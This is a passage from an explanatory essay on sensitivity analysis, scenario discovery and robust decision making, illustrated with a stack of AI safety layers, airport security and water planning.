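| q | 0.01% to 0.34% | 0.32% to 0.64% | 3.66% to 3.97% |
| r | 0.10% to 0.10% | 0.10% to 1.92% | 0.10% to 3.74% |
| h | 0.10% to 0.10% | 0.10% to 0.72% | 0.10% to 3.74% |

From the middle baseline, varying any one input changes the joint miss rate, but the highest rate the analyst sees is 1.92%, about half the true maximum. From the pessimistic baseline, r and h each appear to account for the whole 3.64 points, so adding their swings would count the same increase twice.

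### A sphere inside a cube

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a general version of this objection in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If three inputs are rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1, every possible combination is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves only one input away from its central value at a time can go at most half a unit, to the middle of a face, and never reaches a corner. All her points lie within the sphere that just touches the six faces.

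That sphere fills π/6, or about 52%, of the cube. For n inputs, the share is

π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share falls to 16% for five inputs and 0.25% for ten. So with ten inputs, at least 99.75% of the possible combinations lie outside the region the analyst could have reached. Even this flatters the method, as Saltelli and colleagues note, because her points lie only on a cross of straight lines within the sphere.

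At the corners, several inputs take extreme values together, and the example stack does worst at a corner. A corner is 0.87 units from the centre in three dimensions and 1.58 units in ten, but in both cases the analyst never goes more than 0.5 units from the centre.

The geometry shows where the analyst hasn't looked, but it doesn't show that anything surprising happens there. No practical number of runs can fill a ten-dimensional space, but spreading the runs across it changes several inputs together, which can reveal interactions.

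### How common the method remains

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. They found that 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used global methods, which vary the inputs together or repeat the analysis from many baselines. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model.

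UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a popular account by Saltelli, gives a much higher figure for 2014, with about 96% of analyses flawed. That is probably too high, because the figure came from a text search for the names of known global methods, which misses papers that used a simple global method without naming it.

One-at-a-time analysis is still common in work that guides large decisions. Kozlova and Yeomans examined 131 papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis and dealt with real options, the value of being able to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Of these papers, 66% changed one input at a time, and only four used a global method. *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story* (Taylor and Davis, 2024) examined recent appraisals by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. Every appraisal included one-at-a-time analysis,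 usually as a tornado diagram.

Taylor and Davis object that most of these diagrams show results only for the extreme values of each input. They suggest adding intermediate values and the thresholds at which a decision would change. These additions would make many diagrams more informative, but they would not help with the example stack, because the joint miss rate is 0.1% at every value of r when h is zero.

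### The case for the method, tested on a stack

One-at-a-time analysis of ten inputs takes only 21 runs, one for the baseline and two per input, whereas trying every combination of low and high values takes 1,024. The difference matters if each run is a slow simulation or a week of testing. The results are also easy to interpret. Saltelli and colleagues, who are among the method's sternest critics, grant that when only one input has moved, any change in the result must come from that input.

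For the example stack, one-at-a-time analysis takes seven runs, only one fewer than testing all the combinations of low and high values. The extra run would have been worthwhile, because two of those combinations have joint miss rates above 3.6%.

Analysts also use the method to check their models for mistakes. A large swing from an input that should be irrelevant may reveal a coding error. But in the example stack, a program that ignored r by mistake would produce the same zero swing as a correct one. Moving all the inputs together is a harsher test, because unusual combinations are more likely to make a faulty model crash or produce strange results. Saltelli and colleagues report that analysts rarely run a global analysis without finding errors.

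The best defence of the method concerns models whose inputs have separate effects that add up. Each input then has the same swing from every baseline, and nothing new happens when several inputs move at once. A joint miss rate is not such a sum, but for independent layers its logarithm is:

ln(joint miss rate) = ln(p1) + ln(p2) + ln(p3).

If three layers fail independently, halving one layer's miss rate halves the joint miss rate, whatever the other two miss rates are. One-at-a-time analysis gives correct percentage changes for such a stack, but only if the layers are independent, which is usually in doubt.

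Taking logarithms doesn't help when there are hard cases. Lowering q from 10% to 5% cuts the joint miss rate by 87.5% if h is zero, but barely changes it with the hard cases from the earlier example (h = 5%, r = 90%).

An analyst can still learn from a zero swing by asking what else would have to be true for the input to matter. For r, some cases would have to be hard, which leads her to h.

### Changing pairs, and Morris's method

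An obvious fix is to change two inputs at a time, as 22% of the papers in Kozlova and Yeomans's review did. A grid of joint miss rates for different values of r and h would show the problem in the example stack. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and a failure that needs three conditions at once may not show up in any of them.

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed repeating one-at-a-time steps from many baselines scattered across the input space. For each step, the analyst divides the change in the result by the size of the step to get an "elementary effect". For each input, the average size of these effects, ignoring their signs, indicates how much the input matters, and their standard deviation indicates how much its effect depends on the baseline.

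If each input in the example stack moves across its full range, its elementary effects are the resulting changes in the joint miss rate. Suppose r is 10% in half the baselines and 90% in the other half, with q at 10%. Raising h from 0% to 5% then has no effect in half the baselines and adds 3.64 points in the rest, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.82 points. Raising q from 5% to 15% adds between 0.31 and 0.33 points at every baseline. So h matters far more than q, and its effect depends heavily on another input.

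With ten inputs and ten baselines, Morris's method still needs only about 110 runs. However, the results don't identify which input h interacts with, and a high standard deviation can also come from a curved relationship with no interaction. Analysts therefore often use the method to discard unimportant inputs before a more detailed study.

### Sobol' indices

The most widely used detailed measures divide up the variance of the result. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, varies them all at once and calculates how much of the variance each input causes. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced such indices in 1993, and *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) credits Homma and Saltelli (1996) with a second version, the total index.

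An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if she learned the true values of all the other inputs. Only the total index includes the input's interactions, so a gap between the two indices means the input interacts with at least one other.

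In this version of the example stack, q is fixed at 10%, h is either 0% or 5%, and r is either 10% or 90%. Both values of h are equally likely, as are both values of r, and h and r are independent, so the four combinations are equally likely.

| Joint miss rate | r = 10% | r = 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| h = 5% | 0.10% | 3.74% | 1.92% |
| Average | 0.10% | 1.92% | 1.01% |

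The variance of the four results is 2.48 squared percentage points. The two row averages, 0.10 and 1.92, each lie 0.91 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.91², or 0.83. The first-order index of h is 0.83 / 2.48, or about one third.

To find the total index of h, suppose the analyst knows r but not h. If r is 10%, no uncertainty remains. If r is 90%, the result is either 0.10% or 3.74%, with a variance of 1.82², or 3.31. The average remaining variance is 1.66, two thirds of the original 2.48. By symmetry, r has the same two indices. Each input accounts for a third of the variance by itself, and their interaction accounts for the last third.

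If q can also be 5% or 15% with equal probability, its first-order and total indices are both about 1%. Yet q was the only input that appeared to matter in the one-at-a-time analysis from the ordinary baseline.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, made the same comparison for the kind of network described earlier. They built one from a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic and treated 55 of the network's probabilities as uncertain. The rankings from one-at-a-time derivatives and from Sobol' indices agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5. One probability had the second-largest derivative but Sobol' indices of only about 0.0001, so one-at-a-time analysis can exaggerate an input's importance as well as hide it. Another had a total index almost 14 times its first-order index, which means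 nearly all its influence came from interactions.

Sobol' indices can require a great many model runs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested ways to reduce that number, using a ten-input model of how metals respond to stress. They fitted an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, to about 1,000 runs and calculated the indices from it. The results matched those from two million runs of the model itself. An emulator of a stack of safeguards would need some runs close to the corner to capture the sudden rise in misses there.

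### Shapley effects for linked inputs

The calculation assumed that h and r are independent. But they may be linked, because attackers who find a disguise that works will use it more often. A high r would then make a high h more likely.

Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables*, explain that Sobol' indices can be negative when inputs are dependent, which makes them hard to interpret as shares of the variance. Suppose h and r are both low with probability 0.4, both high with probability 0.4, and otherwise one is high and the other low. The first-order indices are then two thirds each. They add up to four thirds of the variance, so the interaction index must be minus one third.

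Shapley effects avoid this by using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, records how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages the results over every possible order. In the linked example, learning h explains two thirds of the variance if it comes first and one third if it comes after r, so its Shapley effect is one half. The Shapley effect of r is also one half. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one.

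Each added input doubles the number of combinations. Broto and colleagues describe a nuclear-safety study with twelve inputs, which would normally require 4,096 conditional variances. Because the inputs formed two independent groups of six and the model was linear, 128 were enough.

Shapley effects can also assign a share of the variance to an input that the model doesn't use, because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Suppose we add the number of online posts about jailbreaks as an unused input to the version in which h and r are independent. If that number tracks h perfectly, its Shapley effect is 22%, and that of h falls from 50% to 22%. A developer who relied on these figures to decide what to change might try to suppress the posts, which would not make any case easier to catch. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues,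 2022) proposes a different way of dividing the variance, designed to identify unused inputs even when they are correlated with used ones.

### When variance hides a rare joint failure

A rare disaster may add little to the variance if something else causes moderate variation all the time. Suppose the example stack has the same ranges, but h is 5% and r is 90% with a probability of only 1 in 100 each, independently. Both are then high in one future in 10,000. As before, q is 5% or 15% with even odds.

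Now q accounts for about 95% of the variance. The first-order indices of h and r are about 0.05%, and their total indices are about 5%. Analysts commonly simplify a model by fixing inputs with small total indices, but fixing h at zero here would remove the only futures in which the joint miss rate exceeds 0.34%.

The analyst may not even estimate those small indices accurately. If she draws 1,000 futures at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them has both inputs high. Her estimates for h and r would then be close to zero, and nothing in the results would show that the sample had missed anything.

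The ranking also depends on the odds assigned to the inputs. With the same formula and ranges, q accounts for 1% of the variance when every input has even odds, and 95% when hard cases are assumed to be very unlikely. Under deep uncertainty, the parties don't agree on those odds, so a precise set of Sobol' indices may only reflect one party's opinion about how likely hard cases are.

Kozlova and Yeomans describe two alternatives that rely less on variance. Moment-independent measures compare the whole distribution of results before and after the analyst fixes an input. They suit skewed results better but are harder to interpret. In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst divides the runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones and compares the inputs in the two groups. Suppose a run is unacceptable if its joint miss rate exceeds 1%. With even odds, h is 5% in every unacceptable run but in only a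 third of the acceptable ones, and the same is true of r at 90%. The comparison identifies both inputs without using variance, but it requires some unacceptable runs. With the long odds, 1,000 random runs would usually include none, so the analyst would have to search for them deliberately, as in exploratory scenario analysis.

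## Exploratory scenario analysis

An analyst has to change the inputs together to find a failure that occurs only when h and r are both high. In exploratory scenario analysis, she does this across many futures and then looks for what the bad results have in common. She doesn't have to say how likely any future is.

### Experiments on a model

In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) defined exploratory modelling as using computational experiments to reason about systems with significant uncertainty. He distinguished it from the more familiar practice of consolidating knowledge in a model and using the model to predict.

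*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) describes an imaginary combat simulation. Military planners want it to cover every contingency, so programmers include every detail that might matter, and the program grows to several million lines. The planners can run only a few cases, and nobody can easily explain the results. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on a successor. The detail makes the model look realistic without making it accurate. Engineers can check a simulated wind tunnel against experiments, but nobody can check a combat model by repeating a world war.

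When such checks are impossible, Bankes treats each run as an experiment on the model itself, which shows what would follow if the analyst's assumptions were true. If 5% of harmful cases are hard and each layer misses 90% of those, the example stack lets through 3.7% of all harmful cases. The analyst can accept this conditional statement without believing that the 5% or the 90% is correct.

The most useful conclusions hold in every plausible future. The example stack's joint miss rate stays below 1% if fewer than 0.9% of harmful cases are hard, even if the layers miss every hard case. It also stays below 1% if each layer misses less than 35% of hard cases, even if a fifth of all cases are hard. A developer who could establish either condition would not need to know both the share of hard cases and the rate at which layers miss them.

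### Scenario planning and Monte Carlo simulation

In traditional scenario planning, people write a few contrasting stories about the future and discuss how their plans would fare in each. This helps organisations consider more possibilities, but Lempert and colleagues point out that choosing a few stories to stand for many futures can look arbitrary or biased. In exploratory analysis, the analyst first simulates hundreds or thousands of futures, then defines each scenario as a group of them in which the plan fails for similar reasons.

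In Monte Carlo simulation, which also involves many runs, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws values from it at random and reads the results as probabilities. Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, used it to evaluate ways of protecting airport terminals. They assumed, for instance, that vehicle checkpoints would cut the risk from large truck bombs by 85%, give or take 10 percentage points. From such assumptions they calculated the probability that each measure would be worth its cost. Readers who reject the distributions have no reason to accept those probabilities.

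An exploratory analyst may sample futures with the same software, and her runs may look identical, but she doesn't claim that how often a kind of future appears in her sample shows how likely it is.

### From a list of unknowns to failing futures

The analyst begins by listing the uncertainties, options, relations and measures. For the example stack, the uncertainties are h and r. The options are the stacks a developer could build, here only the existing one. The relations are the formulas that connect inputs to results. The measure is the joint miss rate, which the people responsible for the system want to keep at or below 1%. If there were several options, robust decision making would then compare them by regret.

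She then chooses ranges wide enough to include every value that any of the parties thinks plausible, such as 0% to 20% for h and 10% to 100% for r. She keeps q at 10%, which her tests have established.

Each future is a combination of values, one for every input. With many inputs, testing every combination is impractical, so many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling. To generate 1,000 futures, a computer divides each input's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. The sample then covers each input's range evenly, however many inputs there are.

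The computer calculates the joint miss rate in every future, and the analyst marks those above 1%. Here are four possible futures:

| h | r | Joint miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 1.8% | Fails |
| 6% | 50% | 0.8% | Passes |
| 12% | 60% | 2.7% | Fails |
| 18% | 30% | 0.6% | Passes |

The future with the most hard cases passes and the one with the fewest fails, so h alone is a poor predictor of whether a future passes. Over the full ranges, about 54% of futures fail.

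### Finding a simple description with PRIM

A list of 540 failing futures out of 1,000 doesn't help a decision-maker much. In scenario discovery, the analyst searches for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Lempert and colleagues refer readers to *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2010 paper on this method by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert. The box is a set of limits on the inputs, such as "h above 3% and r above 75%".

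A good box does well on three criteria. Density is the share of futures inside the box that fail. Coverage is the share of all failing futures that lie inside the box. Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the box's description. An interpretable box usually limits only two or three inputs.

A common tool for finding boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every future. For each input, it tries cutting off a thin slice at the low end and another at the high end, and it keeps the cut that leaves the highest density. If each slice holds 5% of the futures, the example stack offers four possible first cuts:

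| Futures removed | Density of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Lowest r | 57% |
| Lowest h | 57% |
| Highest h | 53% |
| Highest r | 52% |

Removing the futures with the lowest r is best by a tiny margin, because none of them fail and a very few of those with the lowest h do. The algorithm then repeats the test on the smaller box. It is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time, which limits the effect of one poor cut. After this peeling, it can try putting slices back, a step called pasting.

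Density tends to rise as the box shrinks, while coverage falls. The analyst sees the whole series of boxes and chooses between them. These are some of the possibilities for the example stack, with figures calculated over the full ranges:

| Box | Share of futures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| h above 1%, r above 36% | 68% | 80% | Almost 100% |
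| h above 3%, r above 45% | 52% | 94% | 90% |
| h above 5.5%, r above 55% | 36% | 100% | 67% |
| h above 3%, r above 75% | 24% | 100% | 44% |

The last box contains only failures and covers about 44% of them. It means that the stack fails whenever more than 3% of harmful cases are hard and each layer misses more than three quarters of the hard ones. The box above it also contains only failures and covers more of them, but reporting it alone would give no warning about futures in which 4% of cases are hard and the layers miss nearly all of them. Together the two boxes cover 73% of the failures.

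Some failures lie outside both boxes. In the table of four futures, the one with h at 2% and r at 95% fails, although its h is too low for either box. The boxes miss such failures because they have straight sides, while the border between passing and failing is curved. The analyst could add boxes to follow the curve more closely, but the description would become harder to use.

The best box to report depends on how the developer will use it. A team deciding where to look for trouble needs high coverage, because it could miss a real problem if the box omits failures. High density matters more to a team that must justify an expensive remedy.

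With many inputs and few runs, PRIM can also put a limit on an input that doesn't matter, because the failures in the sample happened to cluster there. The analyst can check by drawing new futures and seeing whether removing that limit changes the box's density. Suppose she had also varied q from 5% to 15%. Every future with h above 3% and r above 75% would still fail, so that box needs no limit on q.

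### A water plan that failed in three conditions at once

Lempert and colleagues describe a real case with the same pattern. In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California made a long-range water plan that took no account of climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, and it failed in 120. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the plan's best estimate.

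A statistical search of the results showed that three of the six uncertain inputs explained the high costs. The plan's costs were high only when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of it reaching the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all at the same time. An analyst who tested these inputs one at a time could have concluded that the plan was safe.

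### Ranges that act as probabilities

Critics can object that the analyst has assigned probabilities after all. By sampling h evenly from 0% to 20%, she gives values between 10% and 20% half of the futures, although she may have no evidence that they are half as likely as not. The choice strongly affects how many futures fail:

| How the analyst samples h | Futures that fail |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0% to 20% | 54% |
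| Evenly from 0% to 5% | 27% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 20% | 24% |

On the logarithmic scale, she draws as many values between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. She also draws h and r separately, which assumes they are independent, though they may be linked.

For this reason, the analyst should not report 54% as the probability that the stack will fail. Changing the ranges alters how often she samples a future but not whether the stack fails in it. A box that contains only failures therefore keeps its density of 100% however she samples it, but the density of a box with mixed results can change. The box with h above 3% and r above 45% has a density of 94% in the original sample, but only 71% if the range for h stops at 5%. Coverage also changes with the ranges, and PRIM may find a different box. Repeating the search with different ranges shows which limits are stable.

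Even a perfectly stable box doesn't show how worried the developer should be, because the conditions in it might be common or almost impossible. People still have to judge how likely those conditions are, but they only need to decide whether the probability is above a threshold. Suppose a remedy costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent in the futures in the box. A developer who wants the lowest expected loss should buy it if those futures have a probability above 10%. Two experts who put the probability at 20% and 60% should therefore both support the remedy, despite their wide disagreement.

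RAND used this kind of reasoning in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues report that its analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs to see when the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The two inputs that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for.

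The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay no compensation, and they estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. With almost any other assumption about compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. They had fixed a crucial unknown at zero, as the analyst in the one-at-a-time example did with h. RAND's map of the two inputs let members of Congress apply their own beliefs about both.

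### Eighteen layers against a bomb

Airport security is harder to assess than water supply because it has many layers, there is little data on how well they work, and opponents can adapt. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lists 21 layers, from intelligence work to the passengers on board. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) estimates how often such layers would stop a terrorist organisation determined to bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger.

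They left out five layers, most of them irrelevant to such a bomb, and added two other obstacles: the bomb may be defective, and the aircraft may survive the explosion. For most of the 18 resulting layers they had little data, so they turned verbal judgements into numbers. "Probably not" became a 25% chance of stopping the attack, and "almost certainly not" became 5%. Then they multiplied the miss rates, assuming independent failures. Their figures imply the following for 1,000 attempts:

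| Stage | Attempts not yet stopped |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 |
| After 12 layers before boarding | 305 |
| After 4 layers in flight | 213 |
| After removing defective bombs | 139 |
| After removing aircraft that survive | 69 |

The layers therefore stop 93.1% of attempts. Without the protection provided by unreliable bombs and resilient aircraft, 21% of attempts would succeed instead of 7%.

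Stewart and Mueller call the result very robust because large changes to the inputs mostly move it by no more than four percentage points. But the share of attacks that succeed varies much more in relative terms. It is 2.7% if every layer is 50% more effective, and more than five times as high, at 14.4%, if every layer before boarding is half as effective.

They defend the independence assumption by arguing that most layers don't affect each other. Sniffer dogs, for example, work the same way whether or not there is an air marshal on the plane. They allow for exceptions, such as passengers who leave a bomber for the marshal to deal with. This is a good argument against functional dependence, but it doesn't address shared difficulty. A well-hidden bomb may be harder for the dogs, the scanners and the officers to find, even if none of them influences the others.

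They also argue that dependence between layers would matter little, because halving or doubling the layers' effectiveness has little effect on the result. But each of those calculations still multiplies the miss rates, so none of them tests the assumption that the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the same 18 miss rates are compatible with anything from 0% to 50% of attacks succeeding. The upper limit is the miss rate of the best layer, the aircraft's ability to survive.

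A figure close to 50% is hard to believe, because the strength of an aircraft has little to do with whether intelligence agencies missed a plot. Overlap among the layers before boarding is more plausible. If the checkpoint would catch every attack that any of the others catches, those 12 layers together miss 70% of attacks instead of 31%, and 16% of attacks succeed overall. An exploratory analyst would ask how much overlap would push the success rate above a given limit. The rate passes 10% a little over a third of the way from independence to complete overlap.

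Stewart and Mueller consider some common causes of failure when they discuss terrorists who adapt. A plotter who tricks an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb might avoid intelligence, police and the no-fly list at once, and the share of attacks stopped would fall to 88.6%. An airport employee who brings the bomb past the checkpoint would lower it to 88.3%. They test these two tactics separately. A plot that combined them would have nearly a one in five chance of success under their formula.

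The same limitation affects some of Stewart and Mueller's advice on spending. The TSA's behaviour detection officers, who watch passengers for suspicious conduct, cost about $200 million a year and fail the cost-benefit test. They say the officers would pass only if attempted bombings rose from 0.15 to one a year, or if the officers were seven times as effective as assumed. But smaller changes together would also be enough, such as 0.4 attempts a year and officers two and a half times as effective as assumed. The case against the programme remains strong, because Stewart and Mueller found no evidence that any officer had ever caught a terrorist planning to attack a flight.

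### The TSA's own model

The TSA and Boeing built a far more detailed model, the Risk Management Analysis Tool (RMAT). Route Fifty's *TSA rolls dice on risk model* (2007) reported that it would use Monte Carlo simulation, which aircraft manufacturers already used in design. RAND later reviewed the tool in *Modeling terrorism risk to the air transportation system* (Morral and colleagues, 2012). RMAT simulates how terrorists plan and choose their attacks, how the layers perform against more than 60 types of attack, and the resulting deaths and economic damage.

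In *TSA Uses Monte Carlo Simulations to Weigh Airplane Risks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had doubted that such a model could work, because random simulations suit random failures, whereas terrorists target weak points. RMAT partly meets this objection by simulating terrorists' decisions, but doing so requires figures for their risk tolerance, preferences, knowledge and how they learn.

In *New report finds TSA risk calculation numbers don't add up*, an Examiner.com article, Hodges (2012) quotes RAND's finding that these inputs required more precision than intelligence or academic research could credibly provide. According to Hodges, RMAT also omitted the psychological and symbolic effects of terrorism, and in one of its results, additional air marshals made hijackers more successful, which the reviewers found hard to understand.

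Risk analysts often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that this calculation is inadequate for terrorism because the three are not usually independent. For example, protecting one target may lead attackers to choose another. The review also found that, except for those used for natural disasters, none of the department's risk methods were adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

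In passages that Stewart and Mueller quote, RAND said that RMAT describes relative rather than absolute risks and could only "partially meet" the TSA's needs. Relative risks can help the agency compare two security programmes, but they can't show whether either prevents enough harm to justify its cost, because that depends on how likely an attack is in the first place.

Even a comparison can be wrong if its assumptions about terrorists are wrong. The TSA could test a ranking by running RMAT with many different assumptions and checking whether the same programme still ranks first. It could then find out which assumptions produce the odd result for air marshals and whether anyone believes them.

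Another RAND report from 2012 came closer to this approach. It found that screening "trusted travellers" more quickly could make aviation security more efficient. AINonline (2012) quotes its researchers as saying they could identify plausible conditions for such a programme even under great uncertainty. According to Skift (2012), they also found that layers sometimes do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Assuming that layers are independent could therefore also lead analysts to underestimate their combined effect.

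The Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough* reports that the Government Accountability Office criticised the TSA for being unable to evaluate how well its security layers deter attacks. The TSA had developed a secret tool to analyse the layers, but the tool covered only some of them.

### Links that the model leaves out

Like sensitivity analysis, exploratory analysis can't reveal a link that is missing from the model. If the model simply multiplied three miss rates of up to 15%, even a million futures would produce no failures for PRIM to analyze at a tolerance of 1%.

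The formula with h and r has the same weakness if the layers share anything else. If all three rely on a service that is down 1% of the time, as in the Bayesian network, the joint miss rate is at least 1.1%, even with no hard cases. None of the futures would then pass, although 46% pass in the model, which omits the service.

Bankes expects such omissions because modellers tend to describe in detail whatever they know how to model and ignore what is difficult, which biases their results in one direction. For example, a developer may have plenty of figures on how often a classifier misses a disguised request but none on how tired reviewers behave. Bankes recommends building several simple models instead of a single large one, and using early results to decide what to model in more detail.

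For the example stack, the analyst could start with a model containing only hard cases, add a second model with a shared service, and see whether the conclusions change. If she makes the service's downtime a third uncertain input, she will find a new box with a single limit. The stack fails whenever the service is down more than about 0.9% of the time, whatever h and r are. She can then compare that limit with the service's records.

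## Robust decision making

Exploratory analysis shows where a given stack fails, but a developer choosing between several stacks also needs a way to compare them when nobody agrees on how likely the bad futures are. Robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND around 2000, is a method for this. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, its purpose is to use computation to make better decisions, not better predictions.

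### The cycle

In a conventional analysis, the parties agree on probabilities and then calculate the best option. In robust decision making (RDM), they start with the options and ask which futures would make each one fail. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2020) illustrates the steps with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy.

Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model in which many simulated buyers decide how to use energy, and set a plausible range for each uncertain input. There were far too many combinations of inputs to test them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most, ran all three policies in each resulting future, and looked for the conditions in which each policy did badly.

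The combined policy could beat the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the new technologies improved with scale or buyers learned about them by adopting them. The last step was to search the untested combinations for counterexamples. If analysts find any, they can design new options or reconsider the ranges, and repeat the cycle.

RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to the decision-makers. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy". Decision-makers still need a standard for judging the trade-offs, and RDM analysts usually offer regret or satisficing.

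### A choice between two extra layers

Suppose a developer can add only one more layer to the example stack. Option A is a fourth layer like the other three. Option B is a set of fixed rules that misses 40% of ordinary cases and 40% of hard cases, independently of the other layers. The rules are much worse than the other layers at catching ordinary cases. Option B is an idealised version of the rule layer Yang measured, whose misses had no detectable link to those of the AI judges.

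The joint miss rates are

with A: (1 − h)q⁴ + hr⁴

with B: 0.4 × ((1 − h)q³ + hr³).

An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available option:

regret = option's joint miss rate − lowest joint miss rate of any option in that future.

The table compares the options in two futures, one with no hard cases and one with the hard cases used before (h = 5%, r = 90%).

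| | No hard cases | 5% hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate with A | 0.01% | 3.29% |
| Joint miss rate with B | 0.04% | 1.50% |
| Regret of A | 0 | 1.79 points |
| Regret of B | 0.03 points | 0 |

If the developer chooses B and no cases are hard, 30 more harmful cases per 100,000 get through than with A. If it chooses A and 5% of cases are hard, about 1,790 more per 100,000 get through than with B. B therefore has the smaller maximum regret.

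B has the lower expected miss rate if the probability of the second future is above 0.03 / (0.03 + 1.79), or about 1.6%. The developer has a reason to prefer A only if they are confident that the probability is lower than that.

This result uses absolute regret. Some analysts use relative regret, which expresses the shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable performance. The ranking here then depends on whether the developer measures performance by the share of cases missed or the share stopped. A has the smaller maximum regret when measured by miss rates, because B lets through four times as much as A when there are no hard cases, while A lets through only 2.2 times as much as B when there are. B again has the smaller maximum when measured by the share of cases stopped. Absolute regret is the better guide for a developer who cares about the number of harmful cases that get through.

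### Meeting a tolerance in as many futures as possible

To satisfice is to look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose "robust satisficing" as a standard for rational choice under severe uncertainty. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then seeks the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. If the futures are a finite sample, an option's score is

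share of futures in which joint miss rate ≤ tolerance.

The next table uses a tolerance of 1% and the ranges from the exploratory analysis (h from 0% to 20% and r from 10% to 100%).

| Stack | Futures that meet the tolerance | Highest acceptable h if the similar layers miss every hard case | Highest acceptable r if 20% of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing three layers | 46% | 0.9% | 36% |
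| With A | 57% | 1.0% | 47% |
| With B | 65% | 2.4% | 49% |

B meets the tolerance in every one of these futures where A does, and in some where A does not. A developer who cares only about staying below 1% should therefore choose B, however it weights the futures.

A stricter tolerance can reverse the ranking. At 0.1%, A is good enough in 27% of futures and B in 22%, and each is good enough in some futures where the other is not. A does better when the hard cases are slightly harder than ordinary ones, and B does better when they are very hard but rare.

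Even B exceeds the 1% tolerance when 5% of cases are hard and r is 90%, so the developer would look for a better option in the next round of the cycle. Adding both A and B lowers the joint miss rate only to 1.3%. An independent layer that missed no more than about 27% of cases would be enough on its own, so the developer might try to improve the rules. Stricter rules could block more harmless requests, so the developer would have to compare the options on false alarms as well as misses.

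### How maximin differs

Under maximin, an older rule for choosing without probabilities, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two futures above, maximin also favours B, whose worst outcome is 1.50%, compared with 3.29% for A.

The decision rules give different answers if the developer adds a third future, in which the hard cases are the same but the safeguard rules catch nothing, perhaps because attackers have learned them.

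| | No hard cases | Hard cases, rules work | Hard cases, rules fail | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 3.29% | 3.29% | 1.79 points |
| B | 0.04% | 1.50% | 3.74% | 0.45 points |

Maximin now selects A, because A's worst case of 3.29% is slightly better than B's 3.74%. It gives no weight to B's large advantage when the rules work. Minimising the maximum regret still selects B, which is never more than 0.45 percentage points behind A. Satisficing with a tolerance of 2% also selects B, because B meets the tolerance in two of the three futures and A meets it in only one.

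The third future also shows how much the argument for B depends on the 40% figure. With these hard cases, B is better than A as long as the rules miss less than 88% of the cases that get past the other three layers.

### The lake study

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simulated lake to compare robust choices with optimal ones. A village wants development, which will add pollution to its lake. If the pollution passes an unknown level, the clear water may suddenly turn murky and stay that way.

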